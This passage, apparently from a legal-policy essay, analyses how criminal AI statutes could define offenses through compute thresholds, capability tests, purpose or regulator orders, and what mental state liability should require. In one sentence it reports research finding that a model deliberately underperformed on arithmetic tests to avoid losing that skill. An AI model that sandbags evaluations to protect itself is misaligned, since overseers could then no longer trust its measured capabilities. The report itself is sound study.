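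The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The New York State Senate's text of the amended New York act has the same wording. Neither mentions synthetic data or abandoned work, so a defense lawyer could argue for a count of 9.6 × 10^25 operations. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the existing thresholds also leave out inference, the running of a finished model. A model writing training data for its successor is doing inference, so the lawyer could also argue on that ground that those operations don't count.

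| Computing work | European Commission | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |
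| Training a larger model for the new one to imitate (distillation) | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts in full | No distinction |

New York originally had a broader rule that covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature removed it in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

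Reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for solving problems, used to be too small to affect the total much. When the EU drafted the AI Act, the initial training on text took 90 to 99 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on the later stages, where the rule of thumb works poorly because the model may write many attempts and learn from only some of them. California's statute counts reinforcement learning but does not specify which operations belong to it. If the model practices by writing programs, other computers must run those programs to test them. Those tests could count toward the total, because the statute covers "integer or floating-point operations" and ordinary software performs integer operations.

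Repeated calculations could also determine whether a run crosses the threshold. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight. A run that the rule of thumb puts at 8 × 10^25 operations would then involve about 1.07 × 10^26. The Commission tells developers to ignore the extra operations, but California's definition, read literally, includes them.

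Low-precision arithmetic, which uses fewer digits for each number, lets many chips do about twice as many operations a second. Developers might argue that an operation with half the digits should count as half an operation, which would reduce 1.2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^25. The Commission rules this out by counting all operations equally. This rule is the easiest to apply, but a developer who switches to a more efficient format reaches the limit sooner.

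The rule of thumb can err most for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations, far above the 10^25 limit for the pause in S. 5493. Counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10^24, well below it. The smaller figure is right because the chips do not perform the other operations. A legislature should therefore define the count by the operations performed and leave the formula out of the statute.

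Fine-tuning someone else's model creates a different problem, because the original developer may have done nearly all the computing. If a law with a 10^25 limit counted that computing, a student who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on a rented machine would be over the limit from the first step. California mostly avoids this, since its definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the EU treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out the original training compute of a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of the EU threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24.

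Other drafters have preferred a separate number for fine-tuning. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, set one at 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight treaty proposals, reports that Scher and colleagues' agreement would ban later training above 10^23 operations. A separate number is better for a criminal law than a fraction, because a defendant can check whether they exceeded it without knowing anything about the original developer's run.

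A statute can settle how to count operations for sparse models and fine-tuning in a sentence each. Most of the remaining disputes change the total by a third or less, so they matter only near the limit. A company that used 10^27 operations without a license would be guilty under any of these counting rules and would have a weak claim that the law was too vague.

The Commission doubts that anyone can write a complete list of which compute counts, because training methods change too fast. It therefore tells developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That standard is too open-ended to define a crime. A legislature could use the Commission's broad count for licensing and a short, closed list of categories for criminal liability. Some developers would move work into categories missing from the list, but they would still need a license and could still face civil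 penalties.

### Numerical lines in existing crimes

Criminal law already uses many numbers, and some of them have needed counting rules. Under federal drug law, selling 1 gram or more of "a mixture or substance" containing LSD brings a sentence of at least five years. Richard Chapman and two others sold 1,000 doses on blotter paper. The drug alone weighed about 50 milligrams, but with the paper it weighed 5.7 grams. In *Chapman v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court counted the paper and rejected the argument that the law was vague. Congress had at least written "mixture", which gave the Court something to interpret. The case for precision is stronger for a compute limit, because training a small model is legal and the limit would separate innocent work from a felony. Drug weight mostly affects the length of the sentence, since selling any amount of LSD is a crime.

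Limits on blood alcohol do separate legal from illegal conduct. In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), a driver argued that nobody can feel when their blood reaches the limit, then 0.10 percent. The California Supreme Court upheld the law because anyone who has drunk a substantial amount knows that they may be close. An AI developer has much better warning. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's view that developers can predict whether a large run will cross the threshold because they have to plan so much of its compute in advance. Developers can also stop a run at any point.

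The 14-day limit on embryo research is the best model for drafting a compute statute. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids researchers to keep a human embryo once the primitive streak, an early sign of the body's layout, has appeared, and treats it as having appeared after 14 days at the latest. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison. Parliament specified when the 14 days begin and excluded any time the embryo spends frozen. A compute statute also needs to specify where the count starts and what it excludes.

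All these numbers are somewhat arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds set sharp boundaries. A driver does not suddenly become dangerous at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent, for example. Courts accept such lines because people can stay on the right side of them. Whether compute tracks danger well enough to justify the line is a question of policy, not notice.

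### Who may change the number

A number in a statute gives clear notice, but it goes out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the EU's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

California's legislature removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The California Department of Technology can now only recommend changes. Before doing so, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.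 Congress could require any agency that sets a criminal threshold to consider the same factors.

The US Constitution lets Congress delegate some of this work. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), two shepherds were prosecuted for grazing sheep in a California forest reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture's rules required. Congress had made it a crime to break those rules and had set the penalty. The Supreme Court upheld the prosecution, treating the rules as details an agency may fill in.

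*Touby v. United States* (1991) is a closer parallel to changing a compute limit. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a designer drug called Euphoria, which the Drug Enforcement Administration had temporarily added to the list of controlled substances. The Court upheld their convictions without deciding whether Congress must give an agency more specific instructions when violating the agency's order can lead to prison. The statute limited the agency's discretion enough to pass even a stricter test. The Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard to public safety, consider listed factors such as the pattern of abuse, and give 30 days' notice. The order expired after a year but could be extended for six months.

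An AI statute could copy these limits and add a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 operations, within which the agency could adjust the threshold. The range would help protect the statute if the Supreme Court restricted delegation, as several justices want. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), three of them objected to letting the Attorney General decide how a registration law applied to people who had committed sex offenses before it passed. The Court kept its more permissive test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), but that was a civil case.

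Congress would also have to delegate the counting rules explicitly. In 2018 the federal firearms agency announced that rifles with bump stocks, which let them fire very fast, were illegal machine guns, although it had treated many bump stocks as lawful for years. The Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that the statute did not cover these rifles. An agency that announced, without clear authority from Congress, that abandoned training counts toward 10^26 operations would risk the same result.

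In the EU, the Commission can use a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to change only "non-essential elements" of a law, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If a member state attached a prison sentence to the EU's compute threshold, a defendant could argue that the threshold is essential because it separates lawful work from a crime.

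Lowering the limit also cannot make past training a crime, because the US Constitution and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbid retroactive punishment. The harder case is a company that lawfully trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations before the limit fell to 5 × 10^25. If those operations count toward the new limit, even an hour of further training to fix a security flaw would be illegal. The new rule should exempt small updates to existing models.

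### Safe harbors, advance rulings and margins

Even carefully written counting rules will leave some uncertainty. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, and an imprecise count is good enough for that. A model that exceeds the EU threshold, for instance, is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the developer can contest that presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A criminal law needs more protection for people who make honest mistakes.

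A safe harbor could protect developers who choose an approved counting method before the run, apply it consistently and keep the records, even if a court later prefers another method. California legislation has included milder versions. SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* measured the cost of training "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Developers may look for whichever method gives the lowest total, so the regulator should approve only one for each kind of model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* also calls for clear measuring standards. The Forum represents major AI developers, who would benefit from a narrow count, so the regulator should not simply adopt the industry's version.

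An advance ruling would help with cases that nobody foresaw. American anti-bribery law has a procedure that an AI statute could copy. A company can describe a planned transaction to the Department of Justice and ask whether the department would prosecute. The department must reply within 30 days of receiving the necessary information. If the answer is favorable, the transaction is presumed legal unless a prosecutor rebuts that presumption. Thirty days is short compared with the time needed to plan a frontier training run. But developers would have to reveal their plans, so the agency would need to keep them confidential.

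The simplest remedy is a margin above the limit. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer could properly report slightly under 10^26 operations when the true figure was almost 1.3 × 10^26. If prison sentences began only at 1.3 × 10^26, that developer would not face one. Police in England and Wales allow a similar margin for drunk driving. The legal limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 milliliters of breath, but they don't normally charge anyone below 40, to allow for errors in the machine. Some AI companies would treat 1.3 × 10^26 as the real limit and train up to it. Civil penalties between the two figures would make that expensive without sending anyone to prison for an estimation error.

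## Should the crime turn on what a model can do instead?

A compute limit is easy to apply because it doesn't require anyone to measure the model's abilities, which are what worry legislators. If the limit is 10^26 operations, a company that trains an enormous weather model above it without a license commits a crime, while one that trains an expert hacking system with 10^25 operations does not. A crime defined by the model's abilities would sort these two cases correctly. But the developer may not find out what the model can do until training is over, and a jury would then have to decide whether the model had the prohibited ability.

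### How compute limits go out of date

President Biden's October 2023 AI order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has held, a developer could now match a 10^26 model from the time of the order with about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the 10^25 figure for the pause in S. 5493. But the average may overstate the gains for small developers, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from changes that help large models far more than small ones.

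The pace may also be rising. Reason reports that the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI takes over the research. Software could then improve very quickly, because better algorithms don't require new factories, and a compute limit might be obsolete before a legislature could meet to change it.

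Developers can also add a lot of ability after the main training with little extra compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's V3 base model to make an experimental version called R1-Zero. The score on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest, rose from about 16 percent to more than 70. This stage took less than 4 percent of the chip-hours used to train V3. Running each problem 64 times and keeping the most common answer raised the score to about 87 percent with no further training.

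Distillation takes even less compute. Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, collected 1,000 worked solutions from a Google Gemini model and fine-tuned a much smaller open model on them. They also made the model continue reasoning when it tried to stop early. Together, these steps raised its score on the same contest from 27 percent to 57 percent, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or roughly 10^19 operations. A compute limit low enough to cover that would also criminalize work that many computer science students do.

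However, Muennighoff and colleagues needed Gemini's answers, and Google had already paid for a large training run to build Gemini. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that someone has already developed through expensive training. A compute limit can therefore still restrain the leading developers, but it does little to restrain followers once a powerful model is available to copy from.

### What S. 5493 would ban

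S. 5493 uses compute only for its temporary pause. Its permanent ban depends on what a system can do, and the sponsors changed the ban's wording before introducing the bill. The September 3 summary from Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan reports that the bill as introduced requires the system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The alternative definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

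Dropping "match" makes the crime much harder to prove. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. People generally use that term for AI that equals human reasoning. Under the September 3 wording, a prosecutor could have made the case with Brockman's remark alone, but the later wording would require evidence that Astra was better than people at most things.

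That is still a strange question for a jury. The answer depends on whether the model is compared with an average adult or a leading specialist. It also depends on how human activity is divided into tasks. There is no official list from which to calculate "most", so a witness who counts every branch of mathematics separately will get a different answer from one who counts mathematics once. Nobody can directly test whether a model meets the definition based on destroying humanity. Experts would have to infer that ability from others, such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and they already disagree about that inference.

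The "precursor" provision probably matters more in practice, because a prosecutor could use it long before superintelligence existed. A system needs only one of six traits to count as a precursor. One, quoted in Reason, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to break into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

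One of Schlangen's objections in Reason is that recursive self-improvement is left undefined. This may not help a defendant much, because the prohibition uses the list of traits. Representative Ro Khanna will face the problem of defining the term more directly. He plans a broader AI bill that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

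Schlangen's objection that the ban would cover current models is more serious. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both phrases are close to the wording of listed traits. One can argue about whether METR's doubling amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

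The list also sets no compute threshold, so it could cover systems that nobody worries about. Pluribus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in 2019, learned to bluff professional players after eight days of training on one server. Read literally, the list would cover Pluribus because it has the capacity to deceive humans. A court would look for a way to exclude a poker program, but the drafters could have written that exclusion themselves.

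Casar has publicly answered that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call reports that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. His answer addresses the pause, which has a compute threshold, but not the precursor ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, have endorsed the bill. Their endorsement is some support for the sponsors' case, since these employees could become defendants under the law, but their statements concern the danger of superintelligence and not the wording of the six traits.

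The sponsors could better argue that the provision is meant to cover current models, which they think are already dangerous enough to need supervised repairs. On the vagueness of the terms, they could use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument, as relayed in Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent it may be too late to act.

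Yampolskiy's point about timing is a strong reason to regulate before there is proof, but a weaker reason to send someone to prison before there is proof. In drug law, experts usually classify a substance before selling it becomes a crime. S. 5493 would leave the classification of a model to the trial. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Warning signs are good grounds for an inspection, and the bill could have used the traits that way.

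Mistakes in the definition matter more because the ban is permanent. An overbroad pause ends when the regulator is ready, but an overbroad permanent ban would last until Congress repealed or amended it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wants a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause of even several years. But he opposed the proposal because it went too far, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), which he wrote before the proposal's full text was out.

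### Proving what a model can do

Criminal law already defines some objects by what they can do. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that shoots, is designed to shoot, or "can be readily restored to shoot" more than one round automatically with a single pull of the trigger. Even for a gun, this capability can be hard to establish. David Olofson lent a man a rifle that fired several rounds at once when the man used it at a shooting range. The rifle did not fire automatically in the federal firearms agency's first test, but it did in a later test that used ammunition with softer primers. The jury convicted Olofson, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Olofson* (2009).

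A model's measured abilities depend on how it is tested. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored in the seventies when it was allowed one try at each problem and in the high eighties when it was allowed 64. Giving a model a search engine, a way to run code, or a better prompt can have a similar effect. If a statute makes it a crime to build a model that can hack a hospital network, the prosecution's expert will test the model with every available tool, the defense's expert will type in a request and get a refusal, and both will report their results truthfully. The statute would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts, the budget and the success rate that count.

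Few agreed tests of model capability exist to write into a criminal offense. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. She finds no accepted method for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and no agreed evaluation methods even for hacking and weapons capabilities. OpenAI proposes that a federal center develop the methods later, together with the companies it will evaluate. Khan concludes that a duty to monitor something undefined cannot bind anyone until a way to measure it exists, and if she is right, the objection applies even more strongly to a criminal offense.

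A court may dismiss charges if experts can't agree on whether an element of the crime is met. American law treats a new drug as illegal if it is "substantially similar" to a banned one. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET because experts disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough, which left the defendants without fair notice. Other courts have been more tolerant of such disagreement. But the chemists in *Forbes* agreed on what the drug's structure was, while experts in an AI case could also disagree about what the model can do.

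A company can forecast how many operations a training run will use more easily than what the finished model will be able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted the model's average error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but acknowledges that some abilities remained hard to predict. A company could therefore start a run that it had good reason to think lawful and find three months later that it had built a forbidden system. If the crime were "developing" such a system, the company would already have committed the forbidden act.

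Sometimes the developer doesn't know what a model can do even then. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make, for example, biological weapons. The people with the best access to the model were still unsure after months to study it, whereas a prosecutor would have to persuade twelve jurors beyond reasonable doubt. The errors can also be systematic. Apollo Research, a testing organization, reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got more multiplication problems wrong after it read in documents that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. A developer who relied on such a test would honestly underestimate the model.

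The September 3 definition was also uncertain because it included systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Whether modification is easy depends on what other people invent. A lawful model could meet the legal definition of superintelligence months later, with its weights unchanged, because someone else published a better fine-tuning method. Since S. 5493 also forbids possession, the company holding those weights could then be committing a crime without having done anything new.

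The worst feature of a pure capability crime may be that it discourages testing. Each evaluation a company runs could produce evidence against it, so a company that tests thoroughly would create more of this evidence than one that tests nothing. Lawyers would advise clients to test less, even though the government learns about dangerous capabilities largely from developers' tests. A statute could reduce this risk by giving a company that promptly reports a dangerous result a fixed period to secure or delete the model, with no liability for having trained it.

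### Crimes based on purpose

The British government took a different approach to AI tools that produce sexual images of children. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, made it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything, including a program or data, that is "made or adapted" for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years. Parliament later amended the bill, so anyone relying on the offense should check its current wording and whether it is in force.

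The words "made or adapted" make the offense depend on a model's purpose rather than its capability. Offenders typically take a general image model and fine-tune it on abuse images. The training files and their messages advertising the result show what the model is for, so the prosecutor doesn't have to measure how good it is. A general-purpose image model is not illegal just because a determined user could get a forbidden picture out of it.

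The offense also made testing legally risky, because a company checking whether its model could produce these images risked committing a crime by making one. In November 2025 the government therefore proposed an amendment that would let it authorize AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to carry out the tests. A law against dangerous AI capabilities would need a similar exemption from the start, because evaluators have to build hacking agents to test whether they work.

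American wiretapping law similarly makes it a crime to manufacture or sell a device if the person knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The statute doesn't cover an ordinary microphone, even though it can record a private conversation, because most of its uses are innocent.

These offenses suit tools with one main use. A legislature could copy them for a model that someone has fine-tuned to design pathogens, or for software made to strip the safeguards from other models. They fit frontier models poorly, because the same training that improves a coding assistant also improves its hacking. A ban on training "for the purpose of building superintelligence" would be easy to enforce only briefly. One company is called Safe Superintelligence and Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs, but both would soon change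 names that suggest that purpose. The ban would then miss the developer who wanted only a model that programs better and ended up with a system that could do AI research unaided, which is the accident that supporters of these bills fear most.

### Combining the designs

The table compares five ways to define the crime.

| Design | Clarity before the act | Over-reach | Under-reach | Ease of proof |
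|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | High, if the statute has counting rules | Large but harmless models | Efficient, distilled or heavily fine-tuned models | Good with complete logs |
| Capability only | Low; the developer may learn the answer after training | Current models and minor systems, if the traits are broad | Abilities that tests fail to bring out | Poor; experts will disagree |
| Purpose | High for single-use tools, low for general models | Researchers, unless testing is exempt | Accidental capabilities and developers who hide their aims | Good with messages or telling training data, otherwise poor |
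| Compute as trigger, capability as aggravating factor | High for the basic crime, lower for the longer sentence | Large but harmless models, at the lower penalty | Dangerous models below the limit | Good for the basic crime, difficult for the aggravating factor |
| Breach of a regulator's order | High, once the developer has the order | Depends on the regulator's judgment | Models that the regulator has not found or tested | Good; the order and the breach are usually documented |

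If compute defines the offense, an unlicensed run above 10^26 operations might carry up to five years in prison, and up to fifteen if the model could, for example, complete a specified set of network attacks without human help. Under *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the prosecution would still have to prove that ability to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, because it raises the maximum sentence. If the prosecution failed, the basic conviction would still stand. The developer would also have fair warning when starting the run, because the run would already be illegal and only its seriousness would be unknown.

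This does nothing about a dangerous model below the limit. S. 2938, Hawley's testing bill, has a partial remedy. Congress Docket notes that the Secretary of Energy could replace the bill's compute threshold through a rule, if Congress approved. The secretary could presumably add an efficiency adjustment or a tested capability to the threshold. Requiring approval protects developers from sudden changes, but Congress would have to act faster than it usually does.

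A quicker approach is to make it a crime to violate an official order. Romney's bill made it a crime to release a model after an official prohibition, which kept the argument about capability out of the criminal trial. A legislature could do the same for training and internal use. The order could apply to a model of any size, so it would also cover distilled models.

The company must have a real chance to contest the order, preferably before anyone breaches it. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat sellers who had charged more than wartime price limits. They could not challenge the limits at their criminal trial because Congress had given them a separate way to do so, through the price administrator and a special court. An AI statute could similarly send disputes about test results to specialist judges, although a modern court might require more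 protection than the meat sellers got.

How well this works depends on the regulator's power and staffing. Khan explains that under OpenAI's proposal, the federal evaluator could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline, so there would be no order for the company to breach. Anthropic's rival framework, also from June 2026, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests, and defying that decision could be made a crime. Neither proposal helps with a developer who trains in secret and never submits a model for testing. Prosecuting that developer requires an offense that is complete before any testing, and training above a compute limit without a license is the easiest to prove.

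## What must the accused have known or intended?

Logs and a list of license holders can prove that a company trained a model above the compute limit without permission, but not what any one person at the company knew. The engineer who tracks the number of training operations may never see the license, and the lawyer who handles it may not understand how the operations are counted. The mental element of the offense, which is what the accused must have known or intended, determines which of them have committed a crime.

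### From strict liability to willfulness

Lawyers rank mental elements by how much a prosecutor must prove about the accused's mind. From lowest to highest, they are strict liability, negligence, recklessness, knowledge and willfulness. Negligence requires that a reasonable person would have noticed the risk, while recklessness requires that the accused noticed it and went ahead. Knowledge requires that the accused was aware, or practically certain, of the fact in question. In most regulatory crimes, willfulness requires that the accused also knew the conduct was unlawful. Proof of a higher element also satisfies a lower one, so someone who knew that a license was missing is also guilty under a law that requires only recklessness.

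Negligence can lead to prison under some American laws. Edward Hanousek supervised work on an Alaskan railroad. While he was off duty at home, a contractor's backhoe hit an oil pipeline, and oil ran into the Skagway River. The jury found him negligent under the Clean Water Act, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Hanousek* (1999). An AI manager who forgot to set the training software to stop at the limit would be in a similar position.

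A legislature can require a different mental state for each element of an offense. For an unlicensed run above 10^26 operations, the prosecutor might have to show that the accused knew that a run took place, that it passed 10^26, that there was no license, and that the law required one. People who work on a run will rarely dispute that they knew it was happening. They could be wrong about its size if a colleague extended it, and about the license if someone misled them. Not knowing that the law required a license is ignorance of the law, which courts traditionally refuse to accept as an excuse.

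The placement of the word "knowingly" in a statute can largely determine what the accused must have known. Ignacio Flores-Figueroa gave his employer identity documents with numbers that belonged to other people. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" used the identification "of another person". In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that he had to know the numbers belonged to someone else, because in ordinary English "knowingly" applies to the whole phrase. An offense of "knowingly training a model with more than 10^26 operations without a license" would therefore probably require that the accused knew the training exceeded that threshold, and perhaps also that they knew there was no license. A drafter who wants a different result should state the required mental state for each element.

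### When the statute is silent

Legislatures often leave out the mental element of an offense, either by oversight or to avoid arguing over it, and American courts usually supply one. Joe Morissette, a scrap dealer, collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider that. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction for converting government property, which is a form of theft. It held that when Congress writes an old crime like theft into a statute without mentioning intent, courts should assume intent is still required.

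The Court recognized an exception for public welfare offenses, such as selling contaminated food. These are modern regulatory crimes that usually carry light penalties, and the accused is normally in a position to prevent the violation. Unlicensed training is also a modern regulatory crime, but a 20-year sentence is much heavier than the penalties these offenses usually carry.

Courts also require less knowledge of the law when the accused handles something obviously dangerous. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the defendants were accused of possessing hand grenades that were not registered to them. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to prove they knew the grenades were unregistered, since nobody would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades is not innocent. Later that year, in *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.*, a company had shipped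 acid without the required description on the shipping papers. The Court held that ignorance of the regulation was no defense, because anyone who knowingly deals in dangerous acid must expect it to be regulated. But the Court noted that a shipper who honestly thought the bottles held distilled water would be innocent.

*Staples v. United States* (1994) limited this reasoning. Harold Staples owned a rifle with parts that let it fire automatically, but he said it had never done so while he had it. The statute did not specify a mental element and carried a penalty of up to ten years in prison. The Court required proof that he knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun. It reasoned that many Americans own guns innocently and that Congress would not lightly impose such a penalty on people who did not know what they had.

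Applied to AI, these cases suggest that the accused must know roughly how large the run is, since its size is what makes it dangerous. That knowledge may be enough, depending on where the limit is set. Someone who spends $100 million on a run of 10^26 operations should expect regulation, as a shipper of acid should. A graduate student who spends $14,000 and crosses the approval threshold in the draft treaty from MIRI's researchers is more like the owner of an ordinary rifle, and a court would probably require more evidence of what she knew.

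The Constitution also limits when a person can be convicted of breaking a law they did not know about. Los Angeles once made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to stay in the city for more than five days without registering with the police. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the city could not convict Virginia Lambert without showing that she knew or probably knew of the duty to register, because she had done nothing except stay in the city. This limit could apply to the possession ban in S. 5493 if a prosecutor charged someone who had legally downloaded a model before the ban and forgotten about it.

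### The British presumption

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government will not support ControlAI's bill but is leaving open narrower measures on national security risks. If such a measure did not say what the accused must have known or intended, British judges would start from *Sweet v Parsley* (1970). Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, rented out rooms in a farmhouse near Oxford and rarely visited. Her tenants smoked cannabis, and a court convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking it. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, holding that when a statute does not specify a mental element, courts presume that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind.

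The presumption is weaker where public safety is at stake. In *Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1985), the Privy Council considered the offense of departing from approved building plans in a "material way", which carried up to three years in prison. It held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the builders knew the change was material, because strict liability on that element would encourage greater care. A prosecutor could compare this to a developer who knowingly extends a training run but doesn't realize that the extension takes it over the limit.

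British courts have also changed the test for recklessness. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because they had not recognized the risk, and abandoned its earlier rule that an obvious risk was enough. ControlAI's draft would partly restore that rule, since it covers people who never considered the risk. The draft would also have the court consider any warnings or test results the accused ignored. Extra precautions would count in the accused's favor only if they were designed to prevent superintelligence, so a company's careful work on containing it would not help.

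Continental Europe is more divided. The European Court of Human Rights allowed a form of strict liability in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), where French customs law presumed that a man who had collected a trunk full of cannabis at an airport was a smuggler. The court required states to keep such presumptions within reasonable limits and preserve the rights of the defense. Germany's criminal code punishes only intentional conduct unless a provision expressly covers negligence, so Germany would have difficulty implementing a treaty that demanded strict criminal liability.

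### Knowing about the license

In a licensing system, the hardest cases will probably involve people who knew the size of the training run but were wrong about the license. The Supreme Court addressed a similar question in *Liparota v. United States* (1985). Frank Liparota had bought food stamps from an undercover agent for much less than their face value, and the law punished anyone who "knowingly" acquired them in an unauthorized manner. The Court held that he could be convicted only if he knew the purchase was unauthorized. It distinguished food stamps from dangerous items such as hand grenades, and reasoned that a looser rule would cover innocent people, such as a shopper who used stamps in a store that charged too much.

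*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) applied similar reasoning to a person's legal status. Hamid Rehaif came to Florida on a student visa and lost his immigration status after his university dismissed him for poor grades. He later fired guns at a shooting range, although federal law bars people who are in the country illegally from possessing guns. The Court held that the prosecutor had to prove he knew about his status. A company whose AI license has lapsed without its knowledge could make the same argument. But this kind of knowledge is often easy to prove. In *Greer v. United States* (2021), the Court observed that people with felony convictions ordinarily know about them, and a company would similarly ordinarily know whether it had a license to run a $100 million project.

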